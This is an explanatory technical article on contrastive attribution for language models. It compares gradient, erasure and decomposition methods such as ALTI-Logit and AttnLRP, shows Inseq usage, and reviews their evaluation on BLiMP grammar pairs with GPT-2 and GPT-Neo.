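For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, erasure needs 1,001 forward passes, while gradient times input needs only one forward and one backward pass. Erasing every pair of tokens as well, to measure how they interact, would add 499,500 forward passes. Running many altered inputs at once can shorten the wait. In models like GPT-2, where later tokens don't affect earlier positions, the calculations for the tokens before the erased one can also be reused. Still, for a single contrast on a long prompt, gradient times input takes far less computation.

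When there are many foils, erasure could require fewer passes than the gradient methods. In one experiment, Yin and Neubig used both gradient methods to contrast each of 80 target words with 10,000 foils in 500 sentences. This produced 800 million explanations and took about 48 hours on eight graphics processors. They omitted erasure because it was slower. But for a sentence of 30 tokens, erasure needs only 31 forward passes to get the logits for all 10,000 foils and every target, as long as the program stores them. The gradient methods, computed in the usual way, need a backward pass for each foil.

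Gradient scores require access to the model's weights and usually more memory than erasure, because the backward pass uses values from the forward pass. Erasure with a replacement word requires only the log-probabilities of the target and the foil, so it can work on a model that someone else hosts, provided the service reports both.

### Contrastive targets in Inseq

Inseq, the Python library that Sarti and colleagues introduced in 2023, can compute all of these scores for most text-generating models in the widely used Transformers collection. Its package page, Inseq's *Intepretability for Sequence Generation Models*, lists gradient norm as `saliency`, gradient times input as `input_x_gradient` and erasure as `occlusion`. A user makes the scores contrastive by changing the quantity to explain. For the dog sentence, the code would look like this:

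```python
import inseq

model = inseq.load_model("gpt2", "input_x_gradient")
out = model.attribute(
    "Can you stop the dog from",
    "Can you stop the dog from barking",
    attributed_fn="contrast_logits_diff",
    contrast_targets="Can you stop the dog from crying",
)
out.show()
```

The first text is the prompt, the second adds the target, and `contrast_targets` gives the same sentence with the foil in place of the target. `attributed_fn` selects the quantity to attribute. Inseq's *Step Functions* identifies `contrast_logits_diff` as the function that Yin and Neubig originally used, and the library's source code computes it as the target's logit minus the foil's.

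Most of Inseq's examples use `contrast_prob_diff` instead, which subtracts probabilities. The "Last week" example showed that converting logits to probabilities can change attribution scores, although Inseq's tutorial *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* says it doesn't. Anyone who wants to explain the log-odds should use the logit version, or set the probability version to return log-probabilities.

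The default display can also hide whether a word favoured the target or the foil. Gradient times input multiplies each coordinate of the gradient by the matching coordinate of the token's vector, and Yin and Neubig add up the products. By default, Inseq instead takes their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) and rescales the scores to total 1. For "keys" the products were 0 and 6, so their sum and norm are both 6. Swapping target and foil changes the products to 0 and −6, so the sum becomes −6 but the norm is still 6. A user who wants to see which words favoured the foil has to select the sum.

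The release notes justify this default partly by citing a 2022 study in which such norms did well on a test of faithfulness, but the default discards half of what a contrastive score is for. It can also rank tokens differently from Yin and Neubig's gradient norm, because they used the L1 norm and the default uses the L2 norm. A token with gradient $(2, 2)$ ranks above one with gradient $(3, 0)$ in the L1 norm (4 to 3) but below it in the L2 norm (2.8 to 3).

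Inseq compares two texts token by token, so their tokens must be paired. Early versions accepted only texts with the same number of tokens. Since version 0.5.0, from December 2023, the lengths may differ, and the library aligns the tokens from the right unless the user specifies another alignment. This suits studies in which the earlier context differs, but it can produce odd comparisons between words. In an example from Inseq's introductory guide, a model might split "helpless" into "hel" and "pless", and "helpful" into "hel", "pf" and "ul". Aligning these from the right would pair "pless" with "ul". The guide calls contrastive attribution in such cases an open research question.

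Sarti and colleagues still maintain Inseq. After almost two years without a release, they published version 0.7.0 in February 2026 and version 0.7.1, which runs on Python 3.10 to 3.13, on 6 March. In their 2023 paper, they advise against using Inseq's explanations in high-risk settings and ask users to check results case by case, because none of the methods is guaranteed to produce scores that reflect what the model did.

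## Methods that divide the logit difference among input tokens

Gradients and erasure measure how the logit difference responds when the input changes, whereas a decomposition method divides the difference itself into contributions from the input tokens. If the logit for "are" is 1.5 higher than the logit for "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", the contributions should add up to 1.5. The steps inside a transformer depend on each other too much for an exact division, so each method treats some of the model's internal values as constants. The choice of constants affects both the contributions and how close their sum comes to the logit difference.

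### The residual stream

Researchers call a transformer's running sum the residual stream. Each position in the text has its own, which starts as the embedding of the token there, and every layer adds to it twice. An attention block adds information from other positions (in models like GPT-2, only from earlier ones). A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then adds something it computes from that position's vector alone. If $x^0$ is the embedding of the last token, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are what the attention block and the MLP add at layer $l$, the final vector is

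$$h = x^0 + \sum_l a^l + \sum_l m^l$$

Its dot product with $w_t - w_f$, the logit difference, is therefore a sum with one term for each addition, as long as the standard deviation in the final normalisation stays fixed. In an invented model with two layers, the 1.5 might break down like this:

| Added by | Contribution to "are" over "is" |
|---|---|
| Embedding of "cabinet" | −0.3 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 0.2 |
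| MLP, layer 1 | 0.1 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 1.9 |
| MLP, layer 2 | −0.4 |
| Total | 1.5 |

The table shows only direct contributions. The MLP in layer 1 may have changed what the attention block in layer 2 did, but the table includes that effect in layer 2's contribution. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* that direct contributions are therefore less informative for early layers, whose effects pass mostly through later ones.

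The table also doesn't show yet how much each word contributes to the logit difference. Information from words other than "cabinet" can reach the last position only through attention, so attention's contribution is the part to divide further.

### From layers to words

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives every available position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head also turns each position's vector into a "value" vector, adds up the values according to the weights, and multiplies the result by a matrix before adding it to the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues treat the weights as constants, along with the standard deviation of the normalisation step before the block. The block's output then becomes a sum with one term per position:

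$$a^l = \sum_j T^l_j(x^{l-1}_j) + b^l$$

Here $x^{l-1}_j$ is the vector of position $j$ as it enters layer $l$, $T^l_j$ stands for everything the heads do to it, and $b^l$ is a bias, a constant that the block adds whatever the text. The contribution of position $j$ at this layer is

$$c^l_j = T^l_j(x^{l-1}_j) \cdot (w_t - w_f)$$

In the example, the 1.9 from layer 2 might consist of 1.5 from the position of "keys", 0.6 from the position of "cabinet" and −0.2 from the rest.

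By layer 2, the position of "cabinet" may also contain information about "keys", copied there by the attention block in layer 1. This could explain why the position favours "are" even though "cabinet" is singular. The simpler of Ferrando and colleagues' two methods, called Logit, does not account for this mixing. It adds up each position's contributions over all layers and attributes the total to the word originally at that position.

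Their other method, ALTI-Logit, corrects for the mixing. It uses their earlier technique, ALTI, to estimate what share of each position's new vector came from each position in the previous layer. The shares for a position add up to 1. Multiplying the tables of shares across layers gives each input word's share of each later vector. ALTI-Logit then divides every contribution among the input words according to these shares.

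Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with the prediction "time", as in "once upon a time". Suppose that two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to "time", and that "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's. "Upon" then receives

$$10 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$$

logits, and the other 8 go to other words. The contrastive score again subtracts the word's total for the foil. For "has" rather than "have" after "A report about the Impressionists", ALTI-Logit correctly singled out "report" in GPT-2 Small. Erasure, gradient norm and gradient times input did not, and they also disagreed with each other.

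The correction's shares describe the whole vector and are the same for every target and foil. This is a weakness for contrastive explanations in particular, because the choice between "are" and "is" depends on one direction in the vector. Suppose "keys" makes up 20% of the vector at the position of "cabinet". ALTI-Logit gives "keys" 20% of that position's 0.6 logits, or 0.12, and may give "cabinet" most of the rest, even though the plural "keys" could be the only reason the position favoured "are".

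The word scores also don't add up to the logit difference, because ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the MLPs' contributions back to words. In the example, the MLPs contribute 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the words and the attention biases share 1.8 logits instead of 1.5. Some biases end up in the word scores, because each head adds constants to its value vectors and the formula divides these among positions in proportion to their attention weights. A word can therefore get credit for a constant simply because a head gave it a high weight.

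### Heads and single units in GPT-2

Each head adds its own vector to the residual stream, so the same arithmetic can score individual heads. Ferrando and colleagues applied it to sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the right continuation is "Evelyn" and the foil is "Lee". In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the position of the right name made large contributions in layers 10 and 11. The contributions from that position raised the right name's logit relative to the foil's in some heads and lowered it in others.

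Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found both kinds of head in a 2023 study and named them name mover heads and negative mover heads. They intervened in the model's computation, while the decomposition only uses values from a normal run, so the agreement is some evidence that the decomposition picks up real mechanisms. A single score per word can hide the heads' opposing effects. If name movers add 4 logits through "Evelyn" and negative movers remove 2.5, the word's score from these heads is just the net 1.5.

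In both GPT-2 Small and the much larger GPT-2 XL, the attention blocks in the last layers contributed most to the logit difference for name completion and for verbs far from their subjects. Ferrando and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models resolve these cases only after collecting enough context.

An MLP divides up even more easily. It consists of thousands of units, each with a fixed output vector $v_i$ and an activation $k_i$ that depends on the text. Each unit adds $k_i v_i$ to the residual stream, so its contribution to the logit difference is

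$$k_i \, \big( v_i \cdot (w_t - w_f) \big)$$

For a given target and foil, the part in the large brackets is constant. A unit that favours "movie" over "movies" in one sentence will therefore do so in every sentence where its activation is positive.

A few units in GPT-2's late layers consistently helped with grammar. Unit 383 favoured singular nouns after "this" or "that", for example "movie" over "movies" after "William described this". Unit 3038 in the same layer favoured plural nouns after "these" or "those". Unit 2187 in layer 12 favoured singular verbs when the subject's main noun was singular, in two separate collections of sentences. These results are averages over many sentences, and Ferrando and colleagues did not switch the units off to see whether the model's grammar got worse. If they had, other units might well have made up for the loss.

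The finding shows a gap in ALTI-Logit's word scores. Unit 383 presumably responds to information that came from "this", but the score for "this" doesn't include what the unit adds. If a model does much of its grammar in MLPs, the word scores will miss part of the evidence. They can still be useful, since in Arras and colleagues' grammar tests ALTI-Logit did better on GPT-2 than the methods that include MLPs.

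### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015 and began with image classifiers, traces contributions back through the MLPs as well. It starts at the output with the whole logit difference and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the input. The amount that a value inside the model receives is its relevance. Ideally, the total stays the same at every layer, from the last layer $L$ to the input:

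$$\sum_i R^L_i = \dots = \sum_i R^1_i = \sum_i R^0_i = \ell_t - \ell_f$$

This is the conservation rule. It doesn't determine how to divide the relevance within a layer, so LRP needs a separate rule for each kind of calculation.

Most of a transformer's calculations are weighted sums. If $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij}$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

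Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2 and a value of 4, which is the sum of 6 from one input and −2 from another. The inputs then receive relevances of 3 and −1. When the contributions nearly cancel, the inputs receive very large relevances that don't mean much. With contributions of 6 and −5.9, for example, the unit's value is 0.1 and the inputs receive 120 and −118, which still add up to 2. Programs that apply the rule directly add a small constant to the denominator to limit this problem.

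If the sum includes a bias, the bias also receives a share of the relevance. Adding a bias of 1 to the 6 and −2 makes the value 5, so a fifth of the relevance goes to the bias instead of the inputs. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) counts this share as preserved because it treats a bias as an extra input that always equals 1. But the share never reaches a word, so the word scores add up exactly only in a model without biases. Arras and colleagues mention that setting all biases to zero is a good way to check an LRP program for mistakes.

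Each MLP unit also passes its value through an activation function, which has one input and one output. The rule assigns all the relevance to that input.

Normalisation is harder to handle because doubling a vector also doubles its standard deviation, so the result hardly changes. Gradient times input therefore assigns almost no contribution to the vector, although the whole output came from it. Achtibat and colleagues calculate that using the gradient for this step would typically lose at least 99% of the relevance. Ali, Schnake and colleagues, in *XAI for Transformers* (2022), named normalisation and attention heads as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. They proposed treating the standard deviation as a constant, which turns normalisation into an ordinary weighted sum. ALTI-Logit and the later versions of LRP do the same.

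### Two treatments of attention

An attention head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the text. Ali and colleagues treat the weights as constants, as ALTI-Logit does, and assign all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, splits it equally between the weights and the values.

Suppose an attention head multiplies a weight of 0.5 by a value of 4, and their product, 2, has a relevance of 2 logits. Gradient times input would assign a relevance of 2 logits to each factor, which counts the same 2 logits twice.

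| Method | Weight | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| LRP with constant weights | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Treating attention weights as constants may be preferable for finding which words supplied information, but explaining why the model used that information requires AttnLRP or a similar method. In "The keys to the cabinet", an attention head may give "keys" a high weight because the word "to" marks "cabinet" as part of a phrase that doesn't determine the verb. With constant weights, "keys" gets credit for supplying the plural, but "to" gets none for directing the head to "keys". AttnLRP can give "to" some credit because it also traces how the weights were computed.

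To trace the weights, AttnLRP has to pass relevance back through a softmax, since a head computes its weights by applying softmax to a set of attention scores. If $x_i$ is the attention score of position $i$ and $s_i$ its weight, the rule is

$$R_{x_i} = x_i \Big( R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j} \Big)$$

AttnLRP then gives half of the result to each of the two vectors, the query and the key, whose product produced the attention score.

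The softmax rule does not conserve relevance. For example, if two positions have attention scores of 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 2 and the second has none, the rule assigns 0.54 to the first score and 0 to the second, so 1.46 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by noting that softmax produces equal weights when all its inputs are zero, as if it contained a hidden bias, and they attribute the missing relevance to that bias.

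That seems reasonable for the total, but the division between the positions is more arbitrary. If the attention scores were 2 and 1, the weights and all later computation would be the same as before, but the rule would give the positions 1.08 and −0.54. The total would still be 0.54, but the second position would now count against the choice instead of being irrelevant to it.

Forcing the softmax step to conserve relevance can give much worse results. Achtibat and colleagues took two ways of doing this from earlier studies and tested them on a question about how high an expedition climbed on Mount Everest in 1922. Both satisfied the conservation rule but gave meaningless relevance values, as large as $10^{15}$, compared with values between −4 and 4 for AttnLRP. The methods had assigned relevance to inputs close to zero, and the rule for weighted sums then divided by those inputs.

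Another problem with splitting products equally is that the explanation depends on the order in which a programmer chose to multiply, even though the model computes the same function either way. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 gets 12 and the 2 and 3 get 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each.

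You et al. confirmed this in small image models whose attention has no softmax, where a program can do the multiplications in either order. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax fixes the order, so two programs that run the same model are unlikely to disagree for this reason. The example still casts doubt on what the halves mean. You et al. also found that constant weights agreed better with erasure, which a later section discusses.

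### LRP as a modified gradient times input

The rules look as if they need special software for every kind of layer, but LRP turns out to be gradient times input on a slightly rewritten model. For weighted sums, the two already agree. Write $g_j$ for the gradient of the logit difference with respect to $z_j$, and let the relevance be $R_j = g_j z_j$. The chain rule gives $g_i = \sum_j w_{ij} g_j$, so

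$$R_i = z_i g_i = z_i \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{R_j}{z_j}$$

which is LRP's rule, apart from the small constant in the denominator.

For other steps, a programmer rewrites the calculation so that its result stays the same but its gradient changes. In the table, square brackets mark the parts that the program treats as constants when it computes gradients. (The machine learning library PyTorch has a command for this, `detach()`.)

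| Step | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | $g(z)$ | $z \cdot [g(z)/z]$ |
| Normalisation | $(x - \text{mean})/\sigma$ | $(x - \text{mean})/[\sigma]$ |
| Attention, constant weights | $A \cdot v$ | $[A] \cdot v$ |
| Attention, AttnLRP | $A \cdot v$ | $\tfrac{1}{2} A \cdot v + [\tfrac{1}{2} A \cdot v]$ |

For example, GPT-2's activation function turns an input of 1 into 0.84, but its slope there is 1.08. If the gradient at the output is 1, the output has a relevance of 0.84. Ordinary gradient times input would assign 1.08 to the input, while the rewritten version assigns $1 \times 0.84 = 0.84$ and conserves the total. AttnLRP's softmax rule needs no rewriting because, as Arras and colleagues prove, it already equals gradient times input for that step.

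A contrastive explanation then needs no more passes than contrastive gradient times input. Weighted sums no longer need a division or the small constant in its denominator. Arras and colleagues' program computed AttnLRP scores faster than the library that Achtibat and colleagues had released, running at 1.8 to 2 times its speed on a small BERT model and about 1.5 to 1.6 times its speed on Llama-3.2-1B. The library's documentation, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, describes LXT's rule-by-rule version as slow.

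*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) uses the record of elementary operations that software for computing gradients keeps during the forward pass. It works backward through this record and applies a relevance rule to each operation, so the model doesn't have to be rewritten. This should make new model designs easier to explain, since most of them combine the same operations in different ways.

Like the other backward passes, Jantsch and colleagues' Layer-wise Target Propagation carries the target's output vector back through the model, with the values from the forward pass held fixed, until there is one direction for each input token. The token's score is the dot product of its embedding with that direction. Jantsch and colleagues explain single targets, but every step is linear in the vector they carry back, so starting from $w_t - w_f$ would give contrastive scores. Their method divides the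 credit in attention between value, query and key by three adjustable weights that add up to 1. Treating attention as constant gives all the credit to the value, while AttnLRP starts with a half for the value and a quarter each for the query and key. Like AttnLRP, the method loses the exact total in the softmax step.

LRP and AttnLRP also score every unit inside the model. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP scores to examine why the language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One MLP unit in layer 17 stood out, and the texts that activated it most were about cold. When the researchers switched it off and strongly boosted a unit associated with sweets, the model instead placed ice bears in a candy store. This goes further than the unit scores for GPT-2 because the researchers changed the model and observed the result. But it is a single example, and boosting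 the sweets unit might have produced the candy store even with the cold unit left on.

### What the totals leave out

All four decomposition methods treat the standard deviation in normalisation as a constant. They handle attention and MLPs differently, so they also differ in which parts of the logit difference they do not assign to any input token.

| Method | Attention weights | MLPs | Missing from the word scores |
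|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Constant | Not traced to words | MLP contributions, some biases |
| ALTI-Logit | Constant | Not traced to words | MLP contributions, some biases |
| LRP | Constant | Traced | Biases |
| AttnLRP | Traced | Traced | Biases, losses in softmax |

How much is missing depends on the model. GPT-2 has biases throughout, whereas Llama models have almost none, so LRP with constant weights should come close to the exact total on Llama. The choice of foil can also matter, since a bias that raises the target and foil logits equally does not change the difference between them.

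Scores that add up to the full logit difference can still be wrong individually. If "keys" has a score of 2, erasing it may not lower the logit difference by 2, because the attention weights and standard deviations that the method held constant would also change. The score measures how much of the difference passed through "keys" in this run, under the method's rules for sharing credit.

### Word order

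"The cabinet to the keys" contains the same words as "The keys to the cabinet" but takes "is" rather than "are", so the correct verb depends on word order. Attention compares vectors regardless of their positions, so transformers need a separate signal for position, called a positional encoding. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Llama models rotate the queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on the position.

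Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that existing versions of LRP leave out the relevance of position. When a model adds a position vector to the token vector, some of the relevance that reaches the input belongs to the position, so the token vectors' scores alone fall short of the total. In three sizes of the image model DeiT, position accounted for between 9% and 22% of all relevance. Scoring the sum of the two vectors avoids this loss, but the result then mixes the token's contribution with that of its position.

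For models that rotate queries and keys, Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as an input. They give it half of the relevance that reaches the rotated queries and keys, and track its relevance separately for each layer. They also construct a small attention model whose output depends only on position, and prove that ordinary LRP gives both of its input tokens a score of zero.

They regard that result as unfaithful, but whether it is depends on what the scores are for. In their tiny model, replacing either token with any other would leave the output unchanged, so zero is the right score if the aim is to show which words mattered. The proof does show that LRP scores cannot show that position mattered. That is a limitation for an example like the keys and the cabinet, where a reader might want to know that "keys" counted because it came first.

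The proposed scores also have problems. In the rotation case, the position's share is half of what the rotated queries and keys received, but those vectors also contain information about the words. This may partly explain why the position scores alone did about as well as AttnLRP in tests that masked words in LLaMA models. Bakish and colleagues also discard negative values when they combine the scores for words and positions. Their rules conserve the total up to that point, but the final scores do not. A word that favoured the foil can no longer have a negative score, so a contrastive version would have to keep the signs.

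## Tests on grammar where the evidence is known

For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the methods described so far can give "keys", "to" and "cabinet" very different scores, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which method is right. Grammar provides a partial check. The subject "keys" requires a plural verb, so an explanation of why a model wrote "are" rather than "is" ought to rank "keys" above the other words. Researchers have run this test on thousands of sentences by marking the word that determines which token is grammatical and checking how highly each method ranks it. The test measures only how plausible the explanations are, because the model may have relied on something other than the marked word.

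### Minimal pairs with marked evidence

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 pairs of English sentences. The two sentences in each pair are as alike as possible, except that one is acceptable and the other isn't. A program generated them from linguists' templates, using a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. The pairs are divided into 67 paradigms of 1,000 pairs, each covering one point of grammar. To check the labels, 20 people judged five pairs from every paradigm. The majority agreed with the label 96.4% of the time, and individual judges 88.6% of the time.

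Researchers normally use BLiMP to see whether a model gives the acceptable sentence in each pair a higher probability than the unacceptable one. Yin and Neubig used it to test explanations instead. They took the two words that differ within a pair as the target and the foil. For each of five grammatical phenomena, they wrote a rule that finds the known evidence among the earlier words.

| Kind of grammar | Text before the choice | Acceptable / unacceptable | Known evidence |
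|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun agreement | Katherine can't help | herself / himself | Katherine |
| Verbs and their arguments | Amanda was respected by some | waitresses / picture | respected |
| Determiner and noun | Tracy praises those lucky | guys / guy | those |
| Negative polarity | Even these trucks have | often / ever | Even |
| Subject and verb | A sketch of lights | doesn't / don't | sketch |

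Software for analysing sentences applies the rules. For the last row, the parser spaCy identifies the noun that is the verb's subject. Yin and Neubig wrote the rules for BLiMP and warned that they may not work on other sentences.

The rule for negative polarity is doubtful even within BLiMP. English allows "ever" only in certain contexts, such as after a negation or "only". The sentence about the trucks has neither, so "ever" is wrong because a word is missing. Deleting "Even" would leave "These trucks have ever slowed", which is just as bad. "Even" arguably matters because replacing it with "Only" would make "ever" acceptable, but an explanation that gave "Even" little weight wouldn't clearly be wrong.

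### How the rankings become one number

Yin and Neubig compared the scores with the marked words in three ways. The dot product adds up the scores of the known evidence. "Probes needed" sorts the tokens from the highest score to the lowest and counts how many come before the first piece of known evidence, so 0 is perfect. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, uses the same sorted list. If the first piece of known evidence has rank $r_s$ in sentence $s$, then over $N$ sentences

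$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_s}$$

If a method ranks the evidence first in one sentence and third in another, the reciprocal ranks are 1 and 1/3, and their mean, the MRR, is 0.67. Moving the evidence from second place to first adds 0.5 to a sentence's reciprocal rank, while moving it from fifth to fourth adds only 0.05. MRR therefore mostly reflects how often the evidence comes first or second. It doesn't measure how far the evidence's score is above the other scores.

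Ferrando and colleagues kept only MRR when they repeated the test. They objected that the dot product favours gradient norm, whose scores are never negative, and that the number of probes needed gives nearly the same information as MRR.

An MRR means little without knowing how long the sentences are. If one of $n$ tokens is the evidence and the scores are random, every rank is equally likely, and the expected reciprocal rank is

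$$\frac{1}{n} \left( 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \right)$$

If one token is the evidence, a random ranking has an expected mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.75 for two tokens, 0.52 for four, 0.34 for eight and 0.14 for 28. Random scores got an average MRR of 0.58 on Yin and Neubig's sentences, about what is expected for three or four tokens. They reached 0.85 on one paradigm, which has sentences like "Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald". The only word before the verb in that sentence is "Jeffrey", so every method ranks the evidence first.

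### Explanations with and without a foil

Yin and Neubig ran the test on GPT-2 and on GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. The table gives the average MRR over all paradigms, first for the predicted word alone and then for the predicted word against the foil.

| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
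| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.58 | – | 0.59 | – |

The foil raised all six averages, though by no more than 0.07. Without it, neither gradient method did better than random scores. (The paper's text speaks of 12 paradigms and its tables list 11. The 11 give slightly different averages, 0.60 and 0.66 for gradient times input on GPT-2, but the same gain.)

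These averages combine large changes in both directions. The next table shows gradient times input on GPT-2 for six paradigms, with the average distance in tokens from the evidence to the target.

| Paradigm | Distance | Random | Ordinary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner directly before noun ("this movie") | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Subject next to verb ("Jeffrey hasn't") | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
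| Determiner, adjective, noun ("those lucky guys") | 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Gender of pronoun ("Katherine … herself") | 2.9 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Verb and its argument ("respected by some waitresses") | 3.3 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Subject, other noun, verb ("sketch of lights doesn't") | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Ordinary gradient times input scores 0.98 when the determiner is right before the noun, as in "this movie". When an adjective separates them, the score drops to 0.35, below chance, although the determiner is still the evidence. This suggests that the method mostly ranks the last token first, whatever it is, and is right when that token happens to be the evidence. The other paradigms fit this explanation. On GPT-2, the ordinary version beat random scores in four of the 11 paradigms, the four where the evidence is almost always right next to the target.

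Attribution methods often favour certain words and certain positions. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, measured both preferences using two transformers and a classification task that was close to random. They found a trade-off, in which the model whose explanations had the stronger position preference had the weaker word preference.

The same bias affects how to interpret the largest gains. On the gender of pronouns, the foil raised gradient times input from 0.47 to 0.79, but random scores got 0.72, so most of the increase only brought the method up to chance. On GPT-2, the contrastive version beat random scores in all 11 paradigms, though by only 0.03 to 0.16.

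After "William described this", the only word that favours "movie" over "movies" is "this", so a good contrastive explanation should nearly always rank it first. Losing the bias toward the last token therefore doesn't justify the drop to 0.60 on these sentences. Contrastive erasure scored 0.36 on them and contrastive gradient norm 0.41, both worse than random. Erasing the last token may disturb the model so much that it hides the effect on singular and plural, but this can't fully explain the low erasure score, since contrastive erasure scored 0.81 on the same paradigm in GPT-Neo.

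Yin and Neubig correlated each paradigm's average distance from the evidence with its gain in MRR from the foil. On GPT-2, the correlation was 0.84 for gradient times input, 0.73 for gradient norm and 0.62 for erasure. They conclude that contrastive explanations are especially good at capturing decisions that depend on distant context. The bias of ordinary explanations toward the last token would produce the same correlation, though, because it would lower their MRR most when the evidence is far away. The distances are also short, averaging no more than four tokens in any paradigm.

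The results for GPT-Neo support the claim less strongly. The correlations were 0.56 and 0.41 for the two gradient methods and −0.51 for erasure, and none reached the size of about 0.6 needed for statistical significance with 11 or 12 paradigms. Adding the foil improved gradient times input in only three of the 11 paradigms. The method's average rose mainly because two of those three improved a lot, and it ended level with the average for random scores.

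The foil helped erasure more consistently, raising its MRR in nine of the 11 paradigms on each model. The largest drop, from 0.96 to 0.56 on GPT-Neo, was in the doubtful paradigm with "Even" and "ever", where ranking "Even" lower may not make the explanation worse.

The number of sentences behind these results matters less than it seems. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates because the sentences they produce vary little in structure and often have implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already conceded that some sentences are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but argued that both sentences in a pair are equally odd. That is a fair defence when comparing the two sentences, but the lack of variety is still a problem for testing explanations, because the evidence sits in much the same place in every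 sentence of a paradigm. A method that favours that place will do well on all of them, so a thousand such sentences amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

### When the model gets the grammar wrong

Yin and Neubig also split GPT-2's results by whether the model gave the acceptable word the higher probability. When it did, using the foil improved every method on every measure. Erasure's MRR, for example, rose from 0.64 to 0.68. When the model preferred the unacceptable word, the results were mixed. The MRR of gradient times input rose from 0.55 to 0.64, while that of gradient norm barely changed and that of erasure stayed at 0.55. Gradient norm and erasure got worse on probes needed, and the dot product for gradient times input fell from 0.24 to −0.05.

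These mixed results don't clearly count against contrastive explanations, because it's unclear what a good explanation of a mistake would look like on this test. Suppose GPT-2 writes "don't" after "A sketch of lights" because it makes the verb agree with the nearer noun. An explanation of why it wrote "don't" rather than "doesn't" should then rank "lights" as the most important word. But the test treats "sketch" as the known evidence, so it would give this correct explanation a low score.

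Ferrando and colleagues found some support for this with ALTI-Logit. In GPT-2 XL, the known evidence tended to add more to the acceptable word's lead when the model got the grammar right than when it got it wrong. They conclude that the model is much more likely to fail when the evidence contributes little. This makes sense, but the evidence's contribution and the model's success aren't independent, because the contributions are parts of the logit difference, which is negative whenever the model errs.

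People who debug models most want to explain mistakes, but grammar tests give little guidance on those. Tan and colleagues explained errors on ordinary benchmarks, where they had no rule to identify the relevant evidence in advance. They judged contrastive scores to be informative for only some of the failures.

### Decomposition methods on the same sentences

Ferrando and colleagues repeated the test with contrastive versions of six methods' scores, counting random scores as one. They used nine of the BLiMP paradigms, along with sentences that require the model to complete a name ("Lee gave a grape to") and natural sentences with distant subjects. Averaging their published values for GPT-2 Small over the nine paradigms gives the following:

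| Method, contrastive | Average MRR, GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.74 |
| Logit | 0.73 |
| Erasure | 0.63 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 |
| Random scores | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.48 |

Logit and ALTI-Logit, which also corrects for how words mix between layers, have almost equal averages but do better on different sentences. ALTI-Logit scored 0.95 to Logit's 0.80 on "A sketch of lights doesn't", while Logit scored 0.95 to ALTI-Logit's 0.81 on "those lucky guys". Ferrando and colleagues suggest that correcting for the mixing helps when the evidence is far away, but it seems to hurt when the evidence is close. On the name sentences, where the right name is about 15 tokens back, both methods ranked it first every time. Gradient times input scored 0.11 there, less than half of what random numbers scored.

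Both decomposition methods did worse when the determiner came directly before the noun than when an adjective came between them. ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 with the adjective and 0.65 without it. This may be because neither method attributes the MLPs' contributions to individual words. If the last token is "this", the MLPs at that position can extract "singular" from it without information from attention.

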